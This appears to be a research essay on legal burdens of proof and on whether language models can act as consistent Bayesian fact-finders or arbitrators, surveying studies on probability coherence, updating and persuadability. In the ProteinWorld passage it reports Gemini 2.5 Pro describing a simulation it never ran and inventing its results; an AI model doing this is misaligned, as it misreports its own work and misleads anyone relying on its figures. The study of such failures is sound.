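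English judges faced this problem in *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985), a case about an old ship that sank off Algeria in calm seas after water poured in through a hole in its side. The shipowners had insurance against "perils of the sea" and suggested that a submerged submarine had hit the ship. The insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge, Mr Justice Bingham, rejected the kind of wear that the insurers proposed. That left the submarine, which he thought highly improbable, and some other kind of wear that nobody could identify. He chose the submarine, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed his decision.

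In the Court of Appeal's *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), Lord Justice Toulson quoted Lord Brandon's reasons for the reversal. Lord Brandon compared Bingham's reasoning to Sherlock Holmes's maxim that once you eliminate the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. He objected that a judge doesn't have to choose between the explanations, and can find that the party with the burden of proof has failed to meet it. He added that the maxim works only for someone who knows enough to rule out every other explanation, and this wreck lay too deep for a diver to inspect the hole. He also thought it contrary to common sense to find an extremely improbable event more likely than not.

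The point about ruling out other explanations is the same as van Fraassen's, and it seems enough to decide the case. The appeal to common sense is weaker, because an event that was very improbable beforehand can become probable given the evidence. Suppose that a submarine would sink a ship like this on one voyage in a million, and that unidentified wear would do so on one in 100,000. The probability that a submarine sank the ship is then 1/11, and the shipowners should lose. If divers had ruled out wear of every kind, a submarine would almost certainly have been the cause, even though such sinkings would be just as rare.

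*Nulty* was about a fire at a recycling centre where Mr Nulty, an electrical engineer, had been working alone. The trial judge ruled out an intruder, which left a cigarette end dropped by Nulty or sparks from an old cable that nobody knew was live. He thought neither was likely taken on its own, but he considered the cable only a remote possibility. The main theory about the cable required a rat to have gnawed through tough insulation and someone then to have pushed the bare section against metal while the power was off. The judge said the cigarette became in law the probable cause because the other causes were "very much less likely".

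The Court of Appeal replied that there is no such rule of law. After eliminating the alternatives, a judge must still ask whether the suggested cause is more likely than not to be true. The court nevertheless upheld the finding against Nulty because it thought the trial judge had been satisfied of this on all the evidence.

Toulson refused to use percentages for past events, but they help to explain why the two cases had different outcomes. If the cigarette is 20 times as probable as the cable and nothing else could have started the fire, the probability that the cigarette caused it is 20/21, or about 0.95. If there is an even chance that the real cause is something nobody has thought of, that probability falls to about 0.48. The shipowners' case left room for such an unknown cause, and the case against Nulty apparently did not. Oddy and MacDonald (2013), in *the burden of proof and competing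 theories on causation*, read *Nulty* as requiring claimants to show that their version more likely than not happened, which is very close to a threshold of one half. In *Christopher Stanley Smith v Turney William Logan & Anor*, another fire case, the judge treated it as uncontroversial that a court should not simply pick the least improbable of the possible causes.

English law also doesn't require the party without the burden of proof to explain anything. Lord Brandon said that the ship's insurers had no duty to suggest a cause, let alone prove one. An insurer that alleges a deliberate fire bears the burden of proof, as both sides accepted in *Smyth v St Andrew's Insurance Plc*. The warehouse owner could therefore win without offering wiring or strangers as an explanation if the probability of guilt was 0.47.

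An AI system told to pick the party whose account better explains the evidence would find against an owner who had pleaded only the wiring. It might well have chosen the submarine explanation too. To avoid this, its designers need to let it conclude that the cause is unknown, as fact-checking systems can, and then have it apply the burden of proof.

### Claims with several elements

Most legal claims have several elements, and the claimant has to establish all of them. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, gives the example of a woman who sues a driver after a crash. She has to prove that he was speeding and that the crash caused her neck injury. Suppose that each element has a probability of 0.7 and that they are independent. There are four possibilities:

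| | Crash caused the injury | Crash did not cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver was speeding | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Driver was not speeding | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The driver is liable only if both elements are true. The claimant wins if she has to prove each element to more than one half, but loses by 0.49 to 0.51 if she has to prove the whole claim to that standard. This difference is called the conjunction problem. To win on the whole claim, she would have to raise the probability of both elements to about 0.71, and Cheng finds it odd that a driver who disputes a second element also makes the first one harder to prove. Sullivan (2019), in *A Likelihood Story*, adds that theft has more elements than murder in most American states, although few people think each element of theft needs stricter proof.

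Cheng proposes comparing the claimant's account with each rival separately. The claimant's account has a probability of 0.49 and the rivals have 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, so she wins. Under this rule, a claimant wins whenever the elements are independent and each has a probability above one half. Cheng lets the defendant combine possibilities within one element, so that "not speeding" covers every legal speed, but not across elements. The warehouse owner could probably plead "the wiring or a stranger", since both deny the single element that the owner set the fire. The driver couldn't plead "either I wasn't speeding or the injury is old", because those possibilities deny different elements.

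This rule can produce verdicts that are very probably wrong. If three independent elements each have a probability of 0.6, the claimant's account has a probability of 0.216 and its strongest rivals have 0.144 each. The claimant wins, despite a 78% chance that at least one element is false and the defendant owes nothing. Cheng derives the comparison from the aim of minimising the harm from mistakes, but he starts with only two possible states of the world. With two elements there are four, and a finding for the claimant is a mistake in three of them, so minimising that harm requires adding the probabilities of all three. Sullivan calls the ban on adding them an ad hoc change to the rules of probability.

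Lazic also says the paradox disappears when the fact-finder compares accounts. He multiplies 0.7/0.3 by 0.7/0.3 and gets odds of 5.4 in the claimant's favour. But those are the odds of both elements being true against both being false, 0.49 to 0.09. They leave out the two cases, each with probability 0.21, in which the driver escapes liability because only one element is false. With those cases included, the claimant's odds are 0.49 to 0.51, or 0.96.

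Allen and Pardo answer that the fact-finder should judge whole stories. The claimant says the driver was speeding and injured her, the driver tells another story, and the more plausible one wins. If the claimant's story wins, every element is established, because the story contains them all. But if the driver told only one story, its probability would be at most 0.21, against 0.49 for hers. They sometimes allow a party's explanation to contain alternatives, and if the driver offered all three alternatives to her story, the combined probability would be 0.51. Allen and Pardo's answer therefore avoids the paradox only if there is a limit on how many alternatives a defendant may combine.

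Di Bello shows how a probabilist could copy their approach. The fact-finder asks how probable the evidence is if the claimant's whole account is true, and never multiplies the probabilities of the elements. Here that gives the same result. Suppose that each element is as likely as not before the evidence, and that the evidence on each has a probability of 0.7 if the element is true and 0.3 if it is false. The prior for the whole account is 0.25. All the evidence together has a probability of 0.49 if the account is true and 0.17 if it isn't, so by Bayes' theorem the posterior is

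0.49 × 0.25 / (0.49 × 0.25 + 0.17 × 0.75) = 0.49.

Di Bello doesn't claim to have solved the paradox, only that a probabilist can have whatever solution Allen and Pardo have.

Schwartz and Sober think the problem is real but rare. Elements usually depend on one another, so the second is often very probable once the first is true. Suppose an insurer has to prove both that an owner set a fire and that he did it for the insurance money. If the first has a probability of 0.7, and the second has a probability of 0.95 given the first, the whole claim has a probability of about 0.67. They also propose that jurors first decide whether the whole claim is more likely than not, and then check each element. If the whole claim is more likely than not, each element must be too, so a failed check reveals a mistake.

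This is probably the best answer for a fact-finder that can do the arithmetic. The claimant in the driving case still loses, but that isn't much of a paradox, because the probability that the driver owes her nothing is 0.51. An AI system that worked through the elements one by one and then found for her would have to ignore its own figures. Whether a court could adopt the proposal depends on its instructions to jurors, and scholars disagree about whether American instructions require proof of the whole claim or only of each element.

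### Gatecrashers and blue buses

Bare statistical evidence is evidence about a group, with no specific information about the person or event in dispute. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There are no receipts, and the organisers sue one spectator chosen at random for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, which is above one half. If the organisers sued everyone, they would win all 1,000 cases, and 499 people would pay twice.

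Laurence Tribe adapted another example from a 1945 Massachusetts case. A bus forces a driver off a dark road, and she sees only that it is blue. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the blue buses in town, and neither side has any other evidence. Cheng reports that courts have generally refused to award damages on evidence like this, and most people seem to agree. Yet if every blue bus is equally likely to cause an accident, courts that always found against the company would be right 80% of the time.

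Relative plausibility gives a simple reason to refuse the organisers a verdict. "This spectator paid" and "this spectator climbed in" explain the organisers' accounts equally well, so neither is the better explanation and the organisers, who have the burden of proof, lose. The bus company wins by the same reasoning. But Pardo and Allen also count fit with background knowledge as a merit in an explanation, and the company's share of the buses seems to be background knowledge. If the fact-finder may use it, the explanation that blames the company becomes the better one. An explanationist who wants to find for the company has to explain why its share of the buses doesn't count.

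Sullivan explains this with likelihood ratios. The prior odds that a spectator didn't pay are 501 to 499. The takings would be the same whether or not this spectator paid, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Sullivan thinks that fact-finders should ignore priors and decide on the likelihood ratio alone, which must exceed 1 in an ordinary civil case and be at least 10 in a criminal one. Under this rule the organisers lose, and they would lose even if 999 of the 1,000 spectators hadn't paid.

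The psychologist Gary Wells devised a version of the bus case that is evidence that people do judge this way. It replaces the market shares with a weigh-station logbook, which records one of the company's buses on the road just before the accident and is right 80% of the time. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Wells's subjects gave the same probability that the company was responsible in both versions. But they often held it liable based on the logbook and rarely based on the market share, a difference that a probability threshold can't explain.

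As advice, though, Sullivan's rule has a serious drawback. Suppose that 999 spectators paid and one didn't, and that a ticket agent thinks she saw the defendant climb in. Sullivan would hold him liable if the fact-finder fully credits her testimony. If her testimony, like the logbook, has a likelihood ratio of 4, the posterior odds are 4 to 999, and the probability that he climbed in is about 0.4%. A court that followed the rule would nearly always be wrong in such cases.

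The rule is also sensitive to how someone describes the evidence. Moving information from the prior to the evidence changes the likelihood ratio but not the posterior. In a footnote, Sullivan supposes that the Blue Bus Company has 8 blue buses and 990 red ones, while its only competitor has 2 buses, both blue. The company still runs 80% of the blue buses. But only 8 of its 998 buses are blue, so the claimant's glimpse of a blue bus has a likelihood ratio of about 125 to 1 in favour of the bus being the competitor's. If every bus is equally likely to be on the road, the prior odds are 499 to 1 that the bus was the company's, and the posterior odds are 4 to 1 that it was, as before.

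Sullivan's strongest argument for ignoring priors is that using them can be unfair, because it lets a fact-finder bring in beliefs about how women drive or how members of some religion behave. American law already bars most use of character evidence to prove what a person did on a particular occasion, even though such evidence may be informative.

Cheng reaches similar verdicts by setting the prior odds at 1, because he thinks both parties should start on equal terms. He admits that this neglects base rates. He also uses this approach to explain why courts accept epidemiological studies, which are statistical too, as evidence that a chemical can cause a disease. Such studies would probably have had different results if the chemical were harmless, so their likelihood ratio is above 1.

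Probabilists who keep priors have usually looked for something else in the case that favours the defendant. Sullivan recounts David Kaye's suggestion that the fact-finder may draw an inference from the lack of better evidence. Richard Posner thought that people resist the 80% figure because they tacitly suspect that the claimant could have found more evidence, and that courts may want to make her look for it. For the rodeo, a very slight inference is enough to defeat the claim, since the odds against the spectator are only 1.004 to 1. In the bus case, the lack of other evidence would have to be at least four times as probable if the company was innocent. This is plausible if the claimant could easily have checked timetables and didn't, but much less so if she looked everywhere. Sullivan objects that such replies avoid the puzzle, which is supposed to be about what to do when the statistic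 is the only evidence.

A probabilist could also accept liability when the statistic is strong enough. Cheng notes that some people who reject liability based on an 80% market share change their minds at 99% or 99.9%. That is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's rule, under which the share never matters unless it reaches 100%.

Language models may be as inconsistent about base rates as people are. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) builds on experiments by Cao and colleagues, whose participants condemned someone for making accurate statistical judgments that seemed unfair. The study first established that two models could solve a base-rate problem about as well as people can. It then asked models to judge a person who had used base rates to decide who was likely to be a doctor, and concluded that models show the same kind of hypocrisy as people. The models were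 making moral judgments about a third person, not reaching verdicts, but the results suggest that an AI fact-finder could use a group statistic in its own calculation and reject the same statistic when a party relies on it.

### Which accounts to compare

The disagreements about the third account and about conjunction have little to do with numbers. Once everyone agrees which rivals count and whether to combine them, a ranking by plausibility and a calculation of probability will normally pick the same winner. Nance (2019), in *The limitations of relative plausibility theory*, separates the question of how a fact-finder works out the strength of each side's case from the question of how strong the case must be, and gives qualified support to relative plausibility on the first and to decision theory on the second. Decision theory needs only a rough overall judgment, such as that the evidence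 favours the claimant by at least two to one. But those odds establish that the owner probably did it only if they are against all the innocent explanations together, not just the wiring.

With bare statistics, by contrast, people can agree on the accounts and still disagree about whether a fact about a group should count against one of its members. This disagreement is partly about fairness, so a designer can't settle it by making a system more accurate. It isn't about whether to use numbers, since Sullivan and Cheng use a formula to reject such evidence.

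## Whether language models can keep their probabilities consistent as evidence comes in

After choosing which accounts an AI fact-finder should compare, a designer who wants it to compute their probabilities still needs a model that can do so. A language model generates its stated probabilities as text, rather than by applying Bayes' theorem to a stored table. Researchers therefore have to test whether these figures obey the probability axioms and change by the right amount when new evidence arrives.

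In October 2026, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, did this with three tests. They were interested in AI systems that do science, but a scientist with several hypotheses and results arriving one at a time has much the same problem as a court. They checked:

- whether anyone could build a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses whatever happens, from the model's stated probabilities;
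- how far those probabilities were from a Bayesian reference, the posteriors that Bayes' theorem gives for the same prior and evidence;
- how much the errors cost when the model used its probabilities to choose what evidence to collect next.

### The same question in separate chats

The Dutch book test used forecasting questions, with ten scenarios for each of three rules. An event and its opposite must have probabilities that add up to 100%. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all three rules when the researchers asked each question in a new chat:

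| Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the US presidency in 2028? | 50% | Will someone who isn't a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| Will Russia hold at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? | 60% | Will it hold at least 75%? | 80% |
| Will conflict between India and Pakistan kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

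The researchers also tested Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model from Google, and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When models answered related questions in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. When a model answered them in one chat, where it could see its earlier answers, violations became much rarer, falling to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one of 30 for Gemma.

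The figures for separate chats probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and they let the models answer with some randomness, so a model might have given different figures for the same question. One pair of questions wasn't quite equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But randomness and loose wording don't easily explain violations in most scenarios, and the contrast with the single chat is large.

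A system that assessed the owner's guilt in one conversation and the wiring fault in another could find both more likely than not. Designers should be able to prevent most such contradictions by keeping related questions in one conversation or by giving each conversation a record of the earlier answers.

A model's probabilities can also shift within a single conversation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had the small model Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. On average, its probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The model had received no new evidence, so if it were consistent, its probabilities shouldn't have moved in a predictable direction. Starting with five separately sampled answers in the context removed most of the drift, although stable probabilities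 can still be wrong.

### Updating with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues used two tasks for the other two tests. In one, 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The task has no fixed list of animals and no outside source of likelihoods, so the researchers asked the model how probable each answer would be for each animal and calculated the reference from those estimates. The task therefore tests whether a model's conclusions agree with its own judgments.

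ProteinWorld is a laboratory puzzle. Each of its five "worlds" has eight fictional proteins and six possible experiments, and the model has to work out which protein it is dealing with. The prompt gives the prior and all the probability distributions needed, so there is one correct posterior. The model can't have memorized the answer in training because the names and numbers are new.

The researchers measured the distance from the reference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(H) is the reference probability of hypothesis H and q(H) is the model's, the distance is

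D = sum over all H of p(H) × log[p(H) / q(H)].

The measure is zero when the model's probabilities are identical to the reference's, and it becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still plausible under the reference. It also suits fact-finding, because under Bayes' theorem an account with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence comes later.

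In a small example with four proteins and one measurement, the correct posteriors were 0.967 for one protein, 0.033 for another, and practically zero for the other two. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave the two leading proteins 0.643 and 0.357, each off by about 0.32. It picked the right protein, but at odds of 1.8 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. That error wouldn't change the verdict in an ordinary civil case, but at a criminal threshold of 0.91 it would turn a conviction into an acquittal. With reasoning mode on, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, it gave exactly the correct figures.

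The overall results were similar. All five models that answered without reasoning moved far from the reference after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a program that followed Bayes' theorem throughout and chose its own questions or experiments. On 20 Questions, the weaker models' final probability for the true answer was close to zero.

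Three of the five models had a reasoning mode, which improved all three on both tasks. On the simple version of ProteinWorld, the distance stayed near zero however many experiments the models ran, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian program. On 20 Questions, it remained mostly consistent for up to ten answers. In the ProteinWorld transcripts that the researchers examined, the remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips or cases where the model ran out of space before finishing. The models also tended to recheck correct answers at great length, which would make them more expensive to use.

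The hard version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods. The practical way to estimate them is by simulation, in which a computer draws a large number of random cases and averages the results. The table shows what Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in one example:

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
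| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, Gemini identified simulation as the right method, but it couldn't run one, so it described a simulation and made up the results. A human arbitrator reading such an answer would see a sound method and a precise figure, with no sign that the calculation never happened. When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it treated average values as certain and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one. With access to code, it wrote a correct program and came very close to the reference. Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and didn't invent a simulation, so not all reasoning models fail this way.

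Earlier systems avoided these problems by asking the model for one likelihood at a time and combining the likelihoods with ordinary software. Filbry and colleagues compared one such system with reasoning models that did both steps themselves, and the models identified the animal in 20 Questions about as often. They conclude that the outside software may no longer be necessary, though they would still keep an explicit record of the current probabilities. For legal use, the older design still has an advantage that the game doesn't test, because it shows every input separately and a party can object to any one of them.

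Stronger models than these were available by late 2026. The best systems may therefore avoid these failures even without reasoning, and they would probably also succeed when using reasoning and code.

### Larger models, and updates that are better for being wrong

One might expect consistency to improve as models grow. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this on models that had been through only the first stage of training, predicting text. In one of their examples, a speaker who prefers "social observers" is about to name a favourite author, and the question is how far that remark shifts the model's odds between Shakespeare and Jane Austen. Under Bayes' theorem,

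log(posterior odds) − log(prior odds) = log(likelihood ratio).

The researchers computed both sides of this equation from each model's word probabilities and measured the correlation between them over 6,460 combinations. The correlation was generally higher for larger models. In the Llama 3 family, it rose from 0.66 at about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 0.74 at eight billion.

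But every model changed its odds too little. The best of the models listed, a Qwen model with nearly 15 billion parameters, shifted on average by only about 0.48 of what the likelihood ratio required. That is roughly like raising every likelihood ratio to the power 0.48, so a ratio of 8 counts as 2.7. Lazic's power c has the same effect, but he proposed it as a deliberate discount for missing evidence. Imran and colleagues don't know why the models shift too little, though the shortfall was larger when the evidence was less probable.

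A correlation also can't detect this kind of mistake, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score. A web page about the same project, also titled *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, reports that larger models deviated more from Bayes' theorem on a measure based on error. So larger models seem better at updating more on stronger evidence, but their posteriors aren't necessarily closer to the correct ones. *BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026) found a similar gap in seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones were better at accumulating evidence about hidden facts, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions.

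*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for a model to incorporate evidence and measures how far each departs from Bayes' theorem. Some were almost exactly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb learned in training. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task, which is the most awkward result for probabilists. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, so calculating exactly from them gives a worse answer.

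Suppose two neighbours say they saw the warehouse owner near the fire, but the second is only repeating what the first told her. The first statement has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the second adds nothing, so with even prior odds the owner's probability should be 4/5, or 0.8. A model that wrongly treats the statements as independent and then applies Bayes' theorem correctly gets odds of 16 to 1, or 0.94. A model that makes the same mistake but moves only half as far on the log scale counts each 4 as 2, so its two errors cancel out and it arrives at 0.8. If the statements really were independent, the correct probability would be 0.94 and the second model's answer would be too low.

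A probabilist can fairly reply that the model needs better likelihoods, since nobody can rely on its errors to cancel out. But forcing the model to follow Bayes' theorem without improving its inputs may make its findings less accurate.

### Training a model to update

Another option is to train the model on examples of good updating. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated customer, then learns which one the customer wanted. Over five rounds, the model should work out how much the customer cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. There are 624 possible customers, few enough for a program to calculate the exact posterior. That program recommended the right flight 81% of the time after five rounds, compared with 47% for human participants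 and 58% for the best model without this training.

The researchers trained three smaller models in two ways. Some learned from the customer's actual choices, and others from the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. Accuracy after five rounds was:

| | Untrained | Trained on the right answers | Trained on the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
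| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The program made mistakes, but it was a better teacher than one that was always right, because its guess was always the one that the evidence supported. In an early round, nobody could predict the right answer from the evidence available. Qiu and colleagues suggest that copying such guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain for as long as it should. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and to shopping for real products.

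Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, investigated what the training had changed inside Gemma. The model trained on the Bayesian program agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. Shuffling the evidence made no significant difference to either model, whereas the order strongly affected how often Pennington and Hastie's mock jurors convicted.

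The researchers then estimated the models' beliefs about the customer from their internal activity. When they altered this activity to represent a different preference, the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations usually changed where they should have and otherwise stayed the same. The other model did little better than chance. When an exact program chose the flight using each model's estimated beliefs, agreement rose by only 2 points for the Bayesian-trained model but by 9 for the other. The Bayesian-trained model was already using its beliefs almost fully, so most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves. Tsvilodub and colleagues still do not call it a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

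It would be hard to train a legal fact-finder this way, because no program can calculate the correct posterior for an arson claim. Past awards are a poor substitute because they record who won, which makes them more like the right answers in this experiment than the Bayesian guesses, and some of them are probably wrong. Training on invented cases with known probabilities might help, but weighing conflicting testimony is very different from inferring a customer's taste in flights.

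### Uneven use of base rates

Updating also needs a sensible starting point, and models don't always have one. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models predicting flips of a biased coin updated broadly as Bayes' theorem requires but often started from a bad prior. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) found that Llama 3.1 70B, playing two-player poker, gave far too little weight to how common different hands are.

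Models do use base rates in other settings. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Before any further evidence, GPT-4o put the chance that the man was the doctor at about 73%, and Claude put it at about 67%. Yet when someone else said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had, both models rated the statement as unfair and inaccurate, even after using base rates themselves earlier in the same conversation. Claude gave it the lowest possible fairness score every time.

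In the surgery case, the charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks, because the models nearly always put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero. If so, anyone who has performed surgery is certainly the doctor, and the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors. So by the models' own figures, the statement they condemned was inaccurate. But this doesn't explain why they also condemned similar statements about butchers, since someone can carve a pig without being a butcher. People judged the statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers less harshly than the one about doctors, while the models condemned the statement in every case.

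The same experiment found a plainer inconsistency. If nurses never perform surgery, learning that someone performed surgery should raise the probability that they aren't a nurse to 100%. Claude always gave 100% when the researchers asked for the likelihoods first, but its median answer was 95% when they asked for them last.

### Where the likelihoods would come from in a real dispute

ProteinWorld gives the model the equivalent of the warehouse table with every row filled in except the posteriors. 20 Questions is a little closer to a real dispute because the model supplies the likelihoods itself, but they concern facts that are mostly easy to look up, such as whether an animal can swim. The reference also uses the model's likelihoods without checking whether they are accurate. For example, a model that assigned zero probability to penguins being able to swim could update with perfect consistency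 and still never guess the penguin.

In a real dispute, the fact-finder has to estimate the probability of accelerant traces after a wiring fault. The warehouse calculation used 0.1 and put the probability that the owner set the fire at 0.47, so the insurer lost. With 0.05, that probability rises to 0.56 and the insurer wins. Both calculations obey Bayes' theorem. A change in wording made Gemini's two answers about deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan differ by more than a factor of three, so a twofold difference in the accelerant estimate would not be surprising.

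These tasks also leave out some complications of real evidence. The reference calculations treat each result as independent once the hypothesis is fixed, and neither task includes a witness who might be lying. A court has to judge whether the wiring complaint explains the owner's visit, and whether to believe the person who made it. New suspects can appear late in a case. Filbry and colleagues let the model add animals to its list during the game, which strict updating does not allow because anything left off the list has a prior of zero. A legal system would need a similar exception.

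The results largely answer the objection that the calculation is too difficult, at least for machines, because a reasoning model with code can read a description of the problem and set up the calculation itself. That would be useful where a laboratory supplies a likelihood ratio for DNA evidence and the parties agree on the other figures. It doesn't help a model judge figures that nobody has supplied, such as how often innocent people buy petrol shortly before a fire.

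Even if a model's probabilities are consistent, it may not decide by them. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat whether a model's actions match its stated probabilities as a separate question and test it on medical diagnosis. A system can avoid this particular mismatch by having ordinary code compare the posterior with the threshold.

To deal with the unreliable likelihoods, a designer could ask the model for each one several times in different words, record the range, and have the code calculate the posterior at both ends. If the model's answers for the accelerant ranged from 0.05 to 0.1, the probability that the owner set the fire would range from 0.56 down to 0.47. The verdict would then depend on how the question was worded, which is a good reason to hold that the insurer hasn't met its burden of proof.

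## How well language models choose between rival accounts

A designer who distrusts a model's likelihoods could tell it to compare the parties' accounts instead. This helps only if the model prefers an account because it fits the evidence, not because it was argued well or presented first. Choosing between accounts is an AI arbitrator's main task. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of this kind of reasoning in language models, treats choosing an explanation as a separate stage from generating the candidates.

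### Scoring explanations on explicit criteria

An early method replaced the model's overall judgment with separate scores. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, used everyday questions about causes and effects, each with two possible answers. They had GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 explain each answer as a chain of if-then steps, and scored the explanations on four criteria:

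- *Consistency*: whether a logic program can use the steps to derive the answer.
- *Parsimony*: how few steps the proof needs and how few new nouns the explanation introduces.
- *Coherence*: how strongly the "if" part of each step supports the "then" part. This is narrower than story coherence, because it covers only one step at a time.
- *Uncertainty*: how much the explanation hedges, with words such as "probably" or "might".

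A simple formula, fitted to a small set of examples, combined the scores and chose the explanation with the higher total. It was right 70–77% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked directly which explanation was better, GPT-3.5 was right 43–63% of the time. The researchers themselves served as the human judges and were right at least 90% of the time.

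Consistency alone was almost useless, with an accuracy of 51–55%, because the models wrote logically valid explanations for wrong answers about as often as for right ones. They made the wrong answers follow by adding premises, so those explanations tended to be longer and to introduce more new concepts. The two measures of parsimony therefore did better, at 53–67%. Hedging was the best predictor overall, at 56–70%.

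Hedging, the most useful criterion, reflects how sure the model seems to be of its answer, so it worked partly as a crude probability. It isn't one of the merits that Pardo and Allen look for in an explanation. But adding it to the other three criteria raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, so most of the improvement over guessing didn't depend on it.

The method would need major changes for a legal case. Each question had only one fact to explain, so the score doesn't measure how much of the evidence an account covers. Counting nouns would also penalise the warehouse owner's account for mentioning solvents, even if the inventory listed them. Current models could probably answer these everyday questions easily without any scoring, but showing that an argument is logically valid still does little to establish whether its premises are true.

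### Appealing explanations and true ones

Chacón Sartori (2026) suggests in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that models may give good-sounding explanations of wrong answers because training rewards text that people find compelling. They may therefore produce what Lipton called lovely explanations more reliably than likely ones.

The evidence comes from two technical tasks in which a model repeatedly proposed a change, explained why it should help, and saw the results. In the first, the model tried to make programs run faster by choosing settings for a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine code. It saw only indirect signs of what the hardware was doing. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 expected its changes to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor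 has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became about 1% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed.

In the second task, the model adjusted the training of a neural network and could see directly what was going wrong. 90% of its explanations matched the measurements, but only 60% of its changes helped. In one case, it correctly diagnosed an unstable training run, but its remedy made the results worse.

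The 90% figure is evidence against the general claim that models give appealing but false explanations. Models seem to explain well when the cause is visible and badly when it is hidden. The two tasks differed in other ways, such as the number of settings to choose from, so visibility may not fully account for the difference in results. Chacón Sartori didn't measure how appealing or coherent the explanations were, but assumed that the required format kept them coherent.

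Even so, the compiler task is the closer analogy to a trial, because a fact-finder sees only traces of a past event. If the explanations in both tasks read equally well, as Chacón Sartori assumes, a reader couldn't have told which set was right 41% of the time and which was right 90% of the time.

### The advocate's skill and the order of the arguments

A judge should be open to persuasion, but not so open that the better lawyer always wins. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how far advocacy moves a model's decision. The study used 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Another set of models, in 20 configurations, acted as judges. Each judge read the facts,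 the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates.

Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate would win half its cases if the quality of the argument made no difference. In fact, the stronger advocate won about 58–70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing it won between 63% and just over 90%. The original paper, from April 2026, reported this effect, and a longer version added tests of order and of one-sided argument. The table shows five of the judges:

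| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Result changes when the order is reversed | Decision changes after an argument for the other side | Same, with the judge's earlier decision shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the first column) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 87% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
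| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

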